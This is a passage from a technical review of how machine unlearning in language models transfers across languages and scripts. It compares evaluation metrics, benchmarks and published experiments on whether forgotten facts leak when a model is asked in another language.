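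Xiang and colleagues had people check 50 samples in each language, using native speakers for all but English. The entailment model agreed with these annotators on 85% of samples in Russian and up to 93% in Chinese. In the three languages where the researchers compared other methods, GPT-5 as a judge agreed with the annotators 94% to 96% of the time, and ROUGE-L 62% to 68%. The checks were done one language at a time, so they don't directly measure how well the entailment model compares a Spanish reply with an English reference.

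A language model can judge answers in another language if its instructions allow for them. Hwang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to accept the required information in any language. They first tested it on sentences paired with their translations, and it judged them equivalent, but a judge that accepted everything would also pass this test. They then tested it on Llama 2's forget-set answers. The judge's score equalled the exact-match rate in four languages and differed by one question in English, so it was rejecting wrong answers. However, it was given only the reply and the required information, not the question, and might accept a reply that lists several countries including the right one.

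*Knowledge Beyond Language*, by an overlapping team, uses a stricter judge. A translation model translates the reply and the reference into English, and GPT-4o-mini then rejects any reply that omits a key fact or adds a new one. This rules out lists of guesses, but it also rejects "born in Mexico in 1971" if the reference gives only the country, even though the reply leaks the birthplace. Translation can also introduce errors because the translation model must be given the source language, and the reply may not be in the language of the question, so the tester has to detect the reply's language.

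How a judge treats partial answers can greatly change the result. Skow and colleagues had their judge distinguish full leaks from partial ones. In the SimNPO models mentioned above, 25% to 32% of answers leaked the full fact, but 47% to 57% leaked at least part of it.

### Counting facts instead of languages

Suppose a tester has scored every answer correctly and now averages the scores for each language. The made-up table below shows which of four unlearned facts about the novelist Mira Toland a model still gets right.

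| Fact | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Correct in at least one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Genre | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Father's job | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| First prize | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Share correct | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

This is model A. Model B also scores 25% in every language, but it answers the birthplace question correctly in all four and has lost the other three facts completely. Someone who asks in all four languages can get every fact from model A but only one from model B.

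*Knowledge Beyond Language* proposes two scores that start from facts. The Knowledge Separability Score (KSS) measures how well unlearning has set the forget set apart from the retain set:

1. For each fact i and language l, take s(i, l), which is either the judge's verdict (1 or 0) or the likelihood of the reference answer.
2. Average over the languages and subtract from 1. This gives the fact's forgetting score, Sᵢ = 1 − mean of s(i, l).
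3. Rank all facts by Sᵢ and measure how consistently the forget set comes out above the retain set.

The ranking yields two scores. KSS-ROC is the chance that a random fact from the forget set has a higher forgetting score than a random retained fact, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. KSS-PR goes down the ranking from the top, takes the share of facts so far that belong to the forget set each time it reaches one of them, and averages those shares. When the forget set is small, damage to retained facts lowers KSS-PR much more than KSS-ROC. Suppose 38 of 3,800 facts are in the forget set, and 100 retained facts rank above all of them. KSS-ROC is still 0.97, but KSS-PR is only about 0.16. Pruning (deleting the parts of the network that respond most to the forget set) showed a similar gap in the paper's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, with a KSS-ROC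 of 0.91 and a KSS-PR of 0.12. NPO scored 0.99 and 0.88.

The Knowledge Persistence Score (KPS) measures how often a fact that seems forgotten in one language survives in others:

1. Choose a base language and collect the forget-set facts that the model gets wrong in it.
2. For another language, find the share of those facts that the model gets right.
3. Repeat for every comparison language and average the shares.

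With English as the base, model A fails on three facts, and each of the other languages recovers one of them, so its KPS is 1/3. Model B has a KPS of 0. KSS ranks the two models in the opposite order. If both still answer every retained question correctly, each of model A's four targets has a forgetting score of 0.75 and the retained facts score 0, so its KSS-ROC is a perfect 1. Model B gets 0.875 because its surviving birthplace ties with the retained facts. KSS also averages over languages, so it can hide a fact that survives in only one language.

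KPS also has weaknesses. A model that answers nothing correctly scores a perfect 0. If only two facts fail in the base language, each one changes that comparison's result by 50 points. Lucky guesses also count as persistence, so the reference model needs a KPS as well.

The paper's experiments used NPO to unlearn 1% of the invented people in eight languages. When the model failed to recall a fact in one of these languages, it could still recall it in a different one 15% of the time on average. The rate was 7% when the failure was in English and 18% when it was in Russian, so a failure in English was better evidence than one in Russian that the fact was gone in the other languages. Pruning had a lower average rate, 9%, but its poor KSS-PR means it also made many retained facts look forgotten.

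### A recommended combination

No single score covers all these cases, so a tester should combine four measurements:

1. Detect the language of every reply and report N-Mix or a similar figure. This shows when scores that depend on matching languages have become meaningless, and it records a fault that users would notice.
2. Have a language model grade each reply as a full leak, a partial leak or no leak, whatever its language. Give it the question as well as the reference answer, and tell it to reject lists of guesses but to disregard extra details. People should check a sample for each language, including wrong replies in unexpected languages, because a judge that is too generous invents leaks.
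3. Compute the likelihood of the reference answer, both in the question's language and in any language the model has switched to, and convert it into residual access. This can find facts that the model declines to state, and the reference model's score corrects for template words.
4. Count the forget-set facts that the model gets right in at least one language, and report KPS and KSS-PR next to that count. The count finds isolated survivors, KPS shows how often they turn up when another language fails, and KSS-PR exposes methods that achieve low leakage by damaging retained facts.

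Comparison with the reference model matters more for the count in the last step than for any other score, because lucky guesses can raise the count. If a model guesses a fact correctly 10% of the time in each of ten languages, and the guesses are independent, it will be right in at least one language about 65% of the time.

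## Querying in other languages and how much comes back

After a model has unlearned facts in one language, questions in another may recover almost none of them or almost all of them. Much of the difference comes from how the model learned the facts. If it learned them in a single language, unlearning in that language usually removes much of its ability to recall them in other languages too. If it learned them separately in several languages, it can still recall most of them in the languages that unlearning left out.

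### Five languages, with the facts taught in one

Xiang and colleagues picked five languages that help separate the effect of script from that of language family. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family (Indo-European), and Chinese shares neither. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the TOFU authors in one language and used DPO to make it unlearn two of them, in that language or another. They then asked the model about those two authors in all five languages. They repeated the unlearning with five different pairs of authors.

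Most of the resulting scores are not very informative, because a Qwen model taught in one language scored only 4 to 16 out of 100 in the others even before unlearning. Scores in the language it was taught in started much higher, so they could fall much further. The table shows how many points those scores changed after unlearning in each language.

| Taught and asked in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in German | Unlearned in Turkish | Unlearned in Russian | Unlearned in Chinese |
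|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

Unlearning nearly always works when it is done in the language the model was taught in. When it is done in any other language, at least 44 points remain, and a model taught in Chinese loses nothing. Small differences between cells mean little because the margins of error are as large as 13 points.

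The strangest result is in the Turkish row, where unlearning in English lowered the Turkish-taught model's Turkish score from 99 to 44. Before unlearning, the model could answer hardly any of the same questions in English, scoring only 11. General damage doesn't explain the drop, because the model's Turkish score on the retained authors fell by only 2 points, from 93. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an English question leads the model to the same internal representation as the Turkish one, even though the model can't put the answer into English. When they told the model to reply in Turkish, its score on English questions rose by 33 points, which supports this explanation.

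The spelling of names might also explain some of the effect. Turkish and German text usually keeps a foreign author's name in Latin letters, while Russian and Chinese text usually respells it. If DPO trains the model to reply "I don't know" to a particular spelling of a name, that reply would carry over from English to Turkish and German but not to Russian or Chinese. The English column of the table fits this pattern quite well.

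Shared spelling can't fully explain why unlearning in English lowers the scores of models taught in other languages. In a single run on Gemma2-9B, unlearning in English lowered a Turkish-taught model's score from 91 to 8, a Russian-taught model's by 60 points and a Chinese-taught model's by 42. The effect also doesn't depend on training the model to refuse. Gradient ascent and NPO, which don't use refusals, lowered a Turkish-taught model's Turkish score by 79 and 60 points respectively when applied in English.

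### 174 languages and scripts

Skow and colleagues ran this kind of test on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor, covers 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them low-resource. They trained a separate copy of three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) on the facts in each of 27 languages, which produced 81 models, and built a reference model for each. They then made each model unlearn the facts in the language it had learned them in, using three methods and the matched stopping rule.

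| | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average removal in the language of teaching | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Average removal in other languages | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

The three methods look equally good in the language of teaching but differ widely in other languages. When both the question and the answer were in another language, RMU removed the knowledge in fewer than one in five languages, and in the worst one about three quarters of the original access remained. When only the question changed language, average removal was between 91% and 96% for all three methods.

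The average removal for gradient difference, 110.5%, can exceed 100% because removal is 1 − R and R can be negative. R is negative when unlearning pushes the probability of right answers below the reference model's level, which is called over-suppression. Suppose the original model gives the right answers in some language a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gives them 0.10. If unlearning lowers the probability to 0.05, removal is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 125%.

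Over-suppression makes the average misleading, because a language with 200% removal can offset two others with 60% each, giving an average of 107% although two of the three still leak. Very high percentages are easy to reach in languages where the original model knew little. With an original score of 0.16 and a reference score of 0.10, a fall to 0.04 counts as 200% removal. Gradient difference left 29% of the languages below the 90% mark despite its average, so the last two rows of the table are a better guide to leaks than the second row.

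The worst-language figures are biased in the other direction, because each model's figure is the highest of between 36 and 117 noisy ratios, some of them based on small gaps between the original and the reference. Part of the 49% for SimNPO may therefore be due to chance. Its worst language also varied a lot between models. Kannada was the most frequent, but it was the worst for only five of the 70 models.

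With RMU, however, the same languages were often the worst. Russian was the worst in 27 of the 70 models and English in 10, whereas by chance each language would be the worst in only one or two. Most of the languages that resisted removal are low-resource, but a tester who checks only low-resource languages would miss some of the largest leaks. English is worth testing whenever the unlearning was done in another language.

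### Facts taught in several languages

In both experiments so far, the model could answer in other languages only with knowledge that had transferred from the language it was taught in. But a famous person's birthplace probably appears in the training data in many languages. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues imitated this by teaching Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, the TOFU facts in ten languages at once, then making it unlearn the facts about two authors in one of those languages.

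After unlearning in English with gradient difference, residual access in the other nine languages, calculated from the published scores, averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.16 in French to 0.82 in Hindi. With NPO the average was 0.84, though unlearning was also incomplete in English.

Xiang and colleagues also taught models in all five of the study's languages, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows Gemma's scores before and after unlearning in English.

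| Asked in | Taught in English only | Taught in all five languages |
|---|---|---|
| German | 86 → 13 | 97 → 27 |
| Turkish | 31 → 2 | 82 → 6 |
| Russian | 47 → 7 | 97 → 58 |
| Chinese | 12 → 8 | 90 → 79 |

After learning the facts only in English, Gemma could answer most of the German questions and nearly half of the Russian ones, but unlearning in English removed most of that ability. When Gemma had also learned the facts in Russian, it kept more than half of its Russian score after unlearning. In Chinese, it kept almost all of its score. Turkish was an exception, since the score collapsed whether or not Gemma had also learned the facts in Turkish. These are single runs, but Qwen shows a similar contrast between close and distant languages.

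Skow and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they used matched stopping in both kinds of experiment. With SimNPO, models that had learned the facts in one language kept an average of 18% of their access in other languages. They also taught models the facts in six languages and applied SimNPO in only one. When that language was English, the models kept an average of 64% to 77% of their access in the other five languages in eight of the nine combinations of model and language set. When asked to write out answers, the models unlearned in English disclosed the full fact 55% of the time on average.

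The two figures come from different sets of test languages, so the gap between them only roughly measures the effect of teaching, but it is large enough to matter when designing a test. If a benchmark teaches its facts only in English, English-only unlearning will probably look safer than it would for facts that the model had read in several languages. Before relying on such a result, a developer should find out in which languages the training data contained the material to be removed.

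### Script, family and share of training data

Models taught in every language show patterns best, because every score starts high and has room to fall. Here are the changes in score for the Qwen model that Xiang and colleagues taught in all five languages, with the Latin-script languages grouped. It scored between 92 and 100 in each language before unlearning.

| Unlearned in | Asked in English | Asked in German | Asked in Turkish | Asked in Russian | Asked in Chinese |
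|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −88 | −45 | −49 | −19 | −8 |
| German | −39 | −84 | −28 | −21 | −8 |
| Turkish | −32 | −30 | −87 | −11 | −5 |
| Russian | −13 | −13 | −11 | −85 | −7 |
| Chinese | −11 | −13 | −13 | −18 | −90 |

Unlearning in one language takes away 28 to 49 points in another when both use the Latin script, compared with 5 to 21 points when at least one uses another script. Turkish behaves much like German here, even though Turkish is unrelated to English.

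The ten-language experiment shows nearly the same split. With gradient difference, residual access between English, French and Indonesian is between 0.16 and 0.28 in all six directions. Indonesian is unrelated to the other two, but all three use Latin letters. Most other pairs are at 0.37 or above. The exceptions are Korean and Japanese, at 0.23 to 0.27 in both directions, and Korean and English, at 0.22 to 0.24. Japanese and Korean have similar grammar, but nothing obvious links Korean with English. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues used only two authors for the forget set, so a few unusual questions could be responsible.

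The evidence that language family affects transfer is weaker. In the table above, unlearning in English lowers the score by 19 points in Russian, which is distantly related to English, and by 8 in Chinese, which is unrelated. But the margins of error are 10 and 5 points, so the true effects could be about the same. Unlearning transfers well between German and English, which are closely related, but they also share a script, so we can't separate the effect of family from that of script.

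Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues tested other kinds of similarity using a database of the grammar and sounds of the world's languages. They correlated the distance between each pair of languages with how much of the unlearned knowledge survived. Distance in syntax, such as differences in word order, had the strongest correlation (0.35 to 0.40, depending on the unlearning method), followed by distance in sound inventory (0.22 to 0.30) and in other features of pronunciation (0.12 to 0.17).

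Even the best of these, syntactic distance, is a weak predictor. Its correlation of 0.40 means that it accounts for about 16% of the variation between pairs. Some of the languages with similar syntax also share an alphabet, and the researchers did not include script as a separate factor, so the correlations don't show whether syntax matters once script is taken into account.

The third candidate is a language's share of the training data. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning spreads further from languages with high coverage, which they take to be English and Chinese. Their numbers support this only for English. Unlearning in English removes an average of 30 points across the other four languages in the table, compared with 24 for German, 20 for Turkish, 14 for Chinese and 11 for Russian. Chinese ranks fourth even though Qwen's developer is a Chinese company and its models are trained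 on a great deal of Chinese text. In the Gemma model taught in all five languages, Chinese ranks last.

The averages favour languages written in Latin letters, since three of the five use them. Russian questions allow a fairer comparison because none of the other languages share Russian's script. Scores on these questions fall by 21 points after unlearning in German, 19 in English, 18 in Chinese and 11 in Turkish. Turkish probably has the least training data of the four, but the margins of error are wide enough that even the gap between it and the others is uncertain.

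Skow and colleagues offer a more practical predictor, which is how much access a language gained when the model learned the facts. Languages that gained the most also tended to lose the most during unlearning. With question and answer both translated, the typical rank correlation between gain and loss was between 0.60 and 0.90 for SimNPO and gradient difference, and between 0.35 and 0.74 for RMU. Some of this correlation is built in, because the original model's score is used to calculate both gain and loss. A language can also lose a lot of access and still leak, so the correlation is no reason to skip testing it. The correlation does suggest that the connections that spread a fact to other languages also help to spread unlearning.

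### Does unlearning in English reach furthest?

A developer who can prepare forget examples in only one language needs to know which language makes unlearning carry over best to the others. Xiang and colleagues would choose a language with a lot of training data. But Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues report cases in which unlearning in French or Russian affected English more than unlearning in English affected them.

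The evidence for French comes from one question about the prizes won by the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After unlearning in English, the model still named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. After unlearning in French, it no longer gave the right answer in English. But its French reply had degenerated into repetitions of a garbled name, so unlearning in French may simply have done more damage. The averages over all forget-set questions show a different pattern. This table gives residual access for each direction, calculated from the published scores, with the unlearning language first and the question language second.

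| Direction | Gradient difference | Gradient difference with drift penalty | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → French | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| French → English | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| English → Russian | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Russian → English | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| English → nine others (average) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Nine others → English (average) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.87 |

English always affects French at least as much as French affects English. The Russian reversal appears clearly in only one column, where the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs. The averages in the last two rows follow the same pattern, with the two directions about equal for two of the methods and English easier to affect than the other languages for the third.

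These models learned the facts in ten languages, while most of Xiang and colleagues' models learned them in one, but this explains little of the difference in results. In the Qwen model taught in all five languages, English still had the largest average effect on the others.

The stopping point is a better explanation, because Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues trained every model for five epochs, however much it had already forgotten. With the drift penalty, unlearning in Russian lowered the probability of the right answers to retained Russian questions from 0.93 to 0.53, while unlearning in English lowered the same measure for English questions only from 0.98 to 0.76. The Russian run seems to have damaged the model much more, which would explain why it had more effect elsewhere. Without the penalty, the probabilities fell by similar amounts, 0.21 for Russian and 0.24 for English, and the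 difference between the directions nearly disappeared.

The researchers' check on ordinary web text also suggests that the same amount of training can damage a model more or less depending on the language used for unlearning. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, increased by an average of 0.55 across the ten languages after unlearning in English, 0.73 after Russian, 1.02 after French and 1.44 after Farsi.

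Skow and colleagues' matched stopping rule avoids this problem. In their models taught in six languages, English was the best single choice in eight of nine cases. The exception was Tiny Aya with a set of Latin-script languages, where Indonesian did best. English was also best in a set where only Spanish shared its script, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on sharing a script with many of the other languages.

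Their results suggest that the choice of high-resource language matters. Japanese was the worst single choice for all three models in that same set. Unlearning in Japanese left 91% to 94% of the access in the other languages, compared with 72% to 77% for English. English is therefore a sensible default for a developer limited to one language, but unlearning in English alone leaves most of the access in place when the model has learned the facts in other languages too.

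### Stereotypes spread more easily than facts

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues ran a second experiment, on stereotypes about nationalities, using the SeeGULL dataset. They turned its entries into multiple-choice questions and translated them into the ten languages. One question describes a person as wealthy and asks where they are from. The options are the stereotyped nationality, three other places, and "Unknown". The researchers penalised the stereotyped answer in one language, rewarded "Unknown", and used general questions from another dataset to keep the model's other behaviour stable.

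Unlearning in English greatly reduced stereotyped answers in every language tested, and NPO gave similar results. Unlearning in other languages often affected more than the language used, though the size of the effect varied. Unlearning seems to have transferred across languages much better here than it did with the TOFU facts.

However, the model can succeed at this task without losing any association between nationality and wealth. It only has to learn to pick "Unknown" when a question has this form, and that habit could easily carry over to a translated version with the same five options. The researchers found that without the general questions, the model also gave neutral answers to unrelated questions, as such a habit would produce. The Japanese results also call for caution, because neutral answers increased greatly after unlearning in almost any language, but perplexity on Japanese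 text rose significantly too.

Asking for the stereotype in a different form, such as a short story about a wealthy traveller, could show whether the model still has it. Without this check, the experiment is good evidence that a trained way of answering spreads across languages, but little evidence that the stereotypes are gone.

### A study that found almost no leaks

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) reached a much more reassuring result. They taught Llama-3.2-3B the TOFU facts in English, then made it unlearn the facts about two authors with NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which also rewards plausible false answers. They then translated the 40 questions about those authors into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Only one of the 280 translations failed a back-translation check, which suggested that they were sound.

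Of the 1,116 replies, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, about 3% in French and 2.5% in Chinese. There were no leaks in Hindi, Arabic or Japanese. English prompts designed to get around the unlearning succeeded 73% to 84% of the time. Gupta and colleagues conclude that clever prompting in English is a bigger threat than plain translation.

Translation alone seems to recover little when the facts were learned only in English. After unlearning in English, Xiang and colleagues' English-taught Qwen model scored 4 to 10 out of 100 in the other four languages. Their Gemma model is better support, because it could answer many of the German and Russian questions before unlearning and lost most of that ability afterward.

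But we can't attribute the 2.95% to unlearning, because the study gives no scores for the original model in the seven languages. That model may have known little in them to begin with. Skow and colleagues used the same Llama model and found that teaching it in one language raised the probability of the right answers in that language by 0.76. In other languages, with question and answer both translated, the average rise was only 0.03. Fewer than 30% of those languages passed their low bar for having accessible knowledge. The ten languages that gained the most all use the Latin alphabet. They include Spanish, French and German, but none of the four languages in which Gupta and colleagues found at most one leak per method.

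After unlearning, even the plainest type of English attack, which mainly told the model to use its training data and answer in full, succeeded on 78% to 83% of the questions. Before unlearning, the average over all attack types was 87.5%. These rates may be somewhat too high, since the automatic judge disagreed with a human on three of ten replies and accepted two false answers. Even so, the English results also show that much of the knowledge was still in the model, so the low rates in other languages must come largely from the model's inability to express it in those languages or from the way the replies were scored.

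The scoring is a separate and serious problem. A reply counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L word overlap with the reference answer was above 0.3. Gupta and colleagues describe translating the questions but not the answers, so they probably compared the replies with English text. These made-up replies to the question about Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace show what would happen in that case. The reference answer is "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait."

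| Reply | Correct? | ROUGE-L | Counted as a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti wurde in Kuwait-Stadt, Kuwait, geboren. | Yes | 0.70 | Yes |
| Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti wurde in Paris, Frankreich, geboren. | No | 0.53 | Yes |
| बासिल महफ़ूज़ अल-कुवैती का जन्म कुवैत सिटी, कुवैत में हुआ था। | Yes | 0.00 | No |

The wrong German reply passes because it repeats the author's name, while the correct Hindi reply shares no words with the English reference. Translating the reference answers might not help, because the most widely used ROUGE package for Python by default discards everything except unaccented Latin letters and digits, so two identical Hindi sentences would also score zero. The model would have scored zero in Hindi, Arabic and Japanese even if it had answered every question correctly.

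The German figure is doubtful for a different reason. It is four questions out of 40 for all four methods, and the Spanish and Chinese counts don't vary between methods either. Methods as different as NPO and RMU are unlikely to leave behind matching numbers of facts in all three languages. A few questions whose short answers consist mostly of the author's name could produce this pattern whether or not the replies were right.

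Running the original and reference models on the same 279 questions, and having a judge read the replies in the language they were written in, would resolve most of this uncertainty. Asking for the answers in English would also be worthwhile. In Skow and colleagues' tests, the same Llama model gained far more access, 0.45 on average, when only the question was in another language and the answer stayed in the language the model was taught in.

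## Changing the question language, the answer language and the script separately

Asking for an unlearned fact in Hindi usually changes the question language, the answer language and the script all at once. A tester has to vary them one at a time to find out which of them allows or blocks access to the fact.

Skow and colleagues call each pairing of a question language with an answer language a route. They call it a native route when both languages are the same. If a model learned Mira Toland's birthplace in English, a tester can change only the question language (asked in Hindi, answered in English), only the answer language (asked in English, answered in Hindi), or both. The tester can also change the script separately, for example by writing Hindi in its native script or in romanized form.

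### Finding a fact and putting it into words

Before any unlearning, Skow and colleagues taught a model the facts in one language and measured how much this raised the likelihood of the right answers on different routes.

| Question in | Answer in | Tiny Aya | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of teaching | Language of teaching | +0.85 | +0.84 | +0.76 | +0.82 |
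| Another language | Language of teaching | +0.49 | +0.47 | +0.45 | +0.47 |
| Another language | The same other language | +0.14 | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.09 |

Changing only the question language preserves more than half of the gain. Also changing the answer language removes about four fifths of what is left. When the answer stayed in the teaching language, all 173 other language-script pairs passed the researchers' filter for accessible knowledge, far more than when both changed.

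Every language passed, which is surprising because these small models can barely read some of them. The scoring method may partly explain this. To compute the likelihood of "Mira Toland was born in Tartu", the tester feeds the model the correct answer word by word and records the probability of each next word. By the time the model reaches "Tartu", it has read "Mira Toland was born in", which is nearly the English question, so it could score well without understanding any of a Wolof question. Subtracting the reference model's score doesn't correct for this, because that model never learned where Toland was born. Scoring the same answers after a blank or unrelated question would show how much of the 0.47 the questions account for.

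Xiang and colleagues avoided this problem by having Qwen2.5-7B write its own answers. They added a sentence to each question telling the model to reply only in the language it had learned the facts in. The table shows the results for the model taught in English. The right-hand column is the starting score plus the reported gain.

| Question in | Score when replying in the question's language | Score when told to reply in English |
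|---|---|---|
| German | 11 | 72 |
| Russian | 15 | 45 |
| Chinese | 14 | 43 |
| Turkish | 10 | 37 |

The German question gains 61 points. The model could evidently read the question and retrieve the fact most of the time, but it could rarely state the fact in German. General weakness in German is unlikely to be the reason, because the same model scored 90 on German questions after learning the facts in German. Retrieval isn't perfect either, since English questions scored 93.

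The gains were smaller for models taught in other languages. English questions gained 33 points on both the German-taught and Turkish-taught models, while questions in any language gained 10 to 12 points on the Chinese-taught model.

The researchers wrote the added sentence in the answer language, so the German question ended with "You must only answer this question in English." The English in the prompt may itself help the model recall what it learned in English. Giving the instruction in German as well would separate this effect from that of answering in English.

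### Does easier retrieval mean that unlearning spreads further?

If questions in two languages reach the same internal representation, as Xiang and colleagues suggest, larger instruction gains should go with stronger unlearning transfer. For all 20 pairs of different teaching and question languages, they compared the gain from answering in the teaching language with the drop in the teaching language after unlearning in the question language. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.50. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.60.

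These correlations support shared access, but a few pairs strongly affect them. When recalculated from the published tables, the Pearson correlation falls to 0.40 without the model taught in Chinese, which had small gains and lost nothing to unlearning in other languages. It rises to 0.66 without the German questions on the English-taught model, which had the largest gain, 61 points, but a drop of only 17. The 20 pairs are also not independent, because they come from only five taught models.

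The instruction gains show that a model can retrieve a fact and still answer wrongly on a native route. A tester who asks only in German and accepts only German replies could therefore miss a fact that the model would give in English. However, the gains were measured before unlearning, so they don't show that the instruction recovers unlearned facts.

Skow and colleagues report high removal rates for the question-only route after unlearning, but these rates can mislead because the starting gains differ so much. With SimNPO, 9% of the access remained when only the question language changed, and 18% when both the question and answer languages changed. The average starting gains were 0.47 and 0.09, so about 0.04 of likelihood remained for the question-only route and 0.02 for the other. The question-only route may therefore still leak more, though the comparison is rough because the 18% covers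 only languages that passed the filter.

Shao and colleagues found that leaks became less likely when they kept the question in the language used for unlearning but told the model to reply in a different one. Average word overlap with the right answers on the forget set fell from 0.066 to 0.024. Their model had learned the facts in all ten languages, so the instruction moved it away from a route it had practised, whereas Xiang and colleagues' instruction moved it back to one. Scores on retained facts fell too, which suggests that the task had simply become harder. Both forget-set figures are well below the 0.21 that the reference model scored on ordinary native routes, so they are poor evidence of surviving knowledge.

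Telling a model to switch languages is therefore most useful when the tester knows, or can guess, which language it learned the fact in.

### One Hindi question in two scripts

Script can matter even when the language and the wording stay the same. The question about Kalkidan Abera's genre, which Skow and colleagues asked in both scripts while keeping the answers in native script, shows this in detail:

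| Question in | Likelihood before | Likelihood after | Share lost | Rise in −log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanized Hindi (used for unlearning) | 0.538 | below 0.001 | over 99.8% | over 6.28 |
| Native-script Hindi | 0.984 | 0.955 | 2.9% | 0.03 |

Calculating residual access exactly would require the reference model's score for this question, but for any reference score up to 0.5, residual access in native script is at least 0.94. The fact therefore remained almost fully accessible, although a test in the script used for unlearning would have indicated complete success.

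The last column connects this question to the wider experiment, which covered 318 facts about 20 authors in 16 training runs. When the unlearning and test questions were in the same script, the negative log likelihood rose on average by 6.05 more with SimNPO, and 8.26 more with RMU, than when their scripts differed. A difference of 6.05 means matching scripts reduced the likelihood by a further factor of about 420.

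That average measures how specific the suppression was, but not how much leaked. If the rise were 10 with matching scripts and 4 with different ones, the gap would be 6, but the rise of 4 would still have cut the likelihood by a factor of 55. The researchers also stopped every run after 100 updates instead of using their matched stopping rule, so some runs may have suppressed the matching script far more than necessary.

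Lizzo and Heck (2026) provide separate evidence on script in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*. They used translated and romanized versions of TOFU to test UNLEARN, a method that finds directions in the weights associated with the forget set and subtracts them. The table gives their forget-quality scores, and they count a score above 0.1 as successful forgetting.

| Unlearned in | Asked in | Llama 3 8B | Aya 23 8B |
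|---|---|---|---|
| English | Romanized Hindi | 0.174 | 0.149 |
| English | Native-script Hindi | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Native-script Hindi | English | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Romanized Hindi | English | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Native-script Hindi | Romanized Hindi | 0.090 | 0.156 |

Forgetting transfers more readily between English and romanized Hindi, in both directions, than between English and native-script Hindi. Since the language is the same, the Latin letters are the likely reason. Aya 23 shows the same pattern in Chinese. After unlearning in English, it passed in pinyin, the standard romanization, with 0.153, but failed in Chinese characters with 0.046.

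However, the failures after English unlearning are less severe than the 0.1 cutoff suggests. Before unlearning, forget quality in native-script Hindi was below 10⁻¹⁵ for both models, so a score of 0.04 means that much of the difference from the reference model had disappeared. Some of that change may be damage to the model, because Llama 3's utility score in native-script Hindi also fell by almost a third. Unlearning in native script carried over to romanized questions fairly well, unlike in Skow and colleagues' experiment. Both studies find a script effect, but its size remains uncertain because their methods differ and Skow and colleagues romanized only the questions.

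Models may have seen too little romanized text to understand it well, but this may not fully explain why they treat the two scripts differently. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that models could translate romanized text into English well, yet the internal units associated with it overlapped little with those for the same language in native script. This was true even for Russian, which the models translated almost as well from romanized text as from Cyrillic.

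Many models read romanized text less well, though, so the baselines must cover each script. In *Script Gap* (2025), five models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on health questions in romanized Indian languages than on the same questions in native script. The Abera question also had a lower likelihood in romanized Hindi before unlearning.

Romanization also comes in more than one form. Skow and colleagues' example, which begins "Mujhē batāiē", is a scholarly transliteration with marks over many vowels. Most people would type something closer to "Mujhe bataiye". The model splits these spellings into different tokens, so a tester should include the informal one.

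### Rewording as a control

Translating a question into Hindi also changes its wording, so a leak may have little to do with Hindi. Asking reworded questions in the original language shows how much the wording matters by itself.

Skow and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reword English TOFU questions using a linguistic catalogue of 25 paraphrase types. They then compared pairs of types on questions that had been reworded both ways, counting a win for the version that made the correct answer more likely. A win rate of 50% is average.

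| Type of rewording | Questions | Win rate before unlearning | Win rate after SimNPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different modal verb (can, could, might) | 28 | 77.7% | 67.6% | −10.1 |
| Information moved into or out of a subordinate clause | 63 | 54.5% | 58.8% | +4.3 |
| Question turned into a request or statement | 100 | 53.7% | 58.1% | +4.4 |
| Information reorganised across clauses or sentences | 89 | 37.3% | 44.2% | +6.9 |
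| Different word order | 80 | 37.6% | 41.7% | +4.1 |

Modal-verb questions gave the most access to unlearned knowledge in all three model families. But they also had the highest win rate before unlearning, and their advantage shrank afterward. They may just be easy questions, and there are only 28 of them. Reorganising the information produced the largest rise in win rate, although it still won less than half of its comparisons. A tester looking for wordings that get around unlearning should consider how much each win rate changed as well as the final ranking.

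Win rates are relative, so they don't measure how much any one wording leaks. In one example, the likelihood of the right name after unlearning was 0.827 for "Tell me the full name of the author born in Baku…" and 0.621 for a version that began "What is" and put the date before the city. The difference is sizeable, but both versions could still be leaking.

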